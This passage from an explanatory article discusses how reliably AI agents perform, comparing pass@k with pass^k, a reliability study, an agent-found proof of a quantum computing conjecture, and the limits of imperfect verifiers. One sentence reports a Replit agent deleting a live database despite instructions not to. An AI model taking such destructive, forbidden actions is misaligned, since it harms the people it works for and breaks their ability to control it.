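where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails every run gets a perfect score of 1. If it improves until it succeeds 90% of the time on every task, the score falls to 0.64, while its pass^5 rises from zero to 59%. Any customer would prefer the second agent. A flat consistency score is therefore compatible with large gains in repeated success. What the study does establish is that recent agents remain unpredictable on tasks that they are able to do.

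The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each. It uses only 26 of the τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in many of the others. It leaves safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent that avoided this 99% of the time would still have an excellent average score. They conclude that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

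### Three days on one proof

Some agents have nevertheless succeeded on problems far beyond any measured time horizon. In November 2026, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The system used a non-public Anthropic model. Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, certified the result.

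Mathematics offers nearly ideal conditions for a long run. A proof checker can flag gaps that the model would miss. Most importantly, only one attempt has to succeed. Failed attempts use computing time but do no damage, and the agent can return to any earlier point.

When a checker can identify a correct proof, an agent needs to find one only once. If it succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one proof in 300 attempts. Payments must all be correct, and an agent that makes 99% of them correctly has only a 5% chance of making 300 in a row without an error. An agent can therefore make a historic discovery and still be too unreliable to handle a company's accounts. Pass@k is the relevant measure for the proof, and pass^k is the relevant measure for the payments.

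One success also doesn't show how often similar runs fail. Companies announce the conjectures their systems prove, but seldom the ones a system worked on for three days without result. No one can place the proof on METR's scale either, because no person had ever completed the task. People also still have to check that the formal statement expresses the conjecture mathematicians had in mind, because even a perfect proof checker can't check that.

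Repeated attempts become much less useful when the verifier is imperfect. Suppose again that 1% of attempts are right, and that the verifier accepts all of these but also accepts one wrong attempt in 100. For every 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. A test suite for ordinary software may well let through more than one faulty program in 100. In that case, letting an agent that rarely succeeds run for longer won't make it reliable, and the user needs either a stricter verifier or an agent that is right more often.
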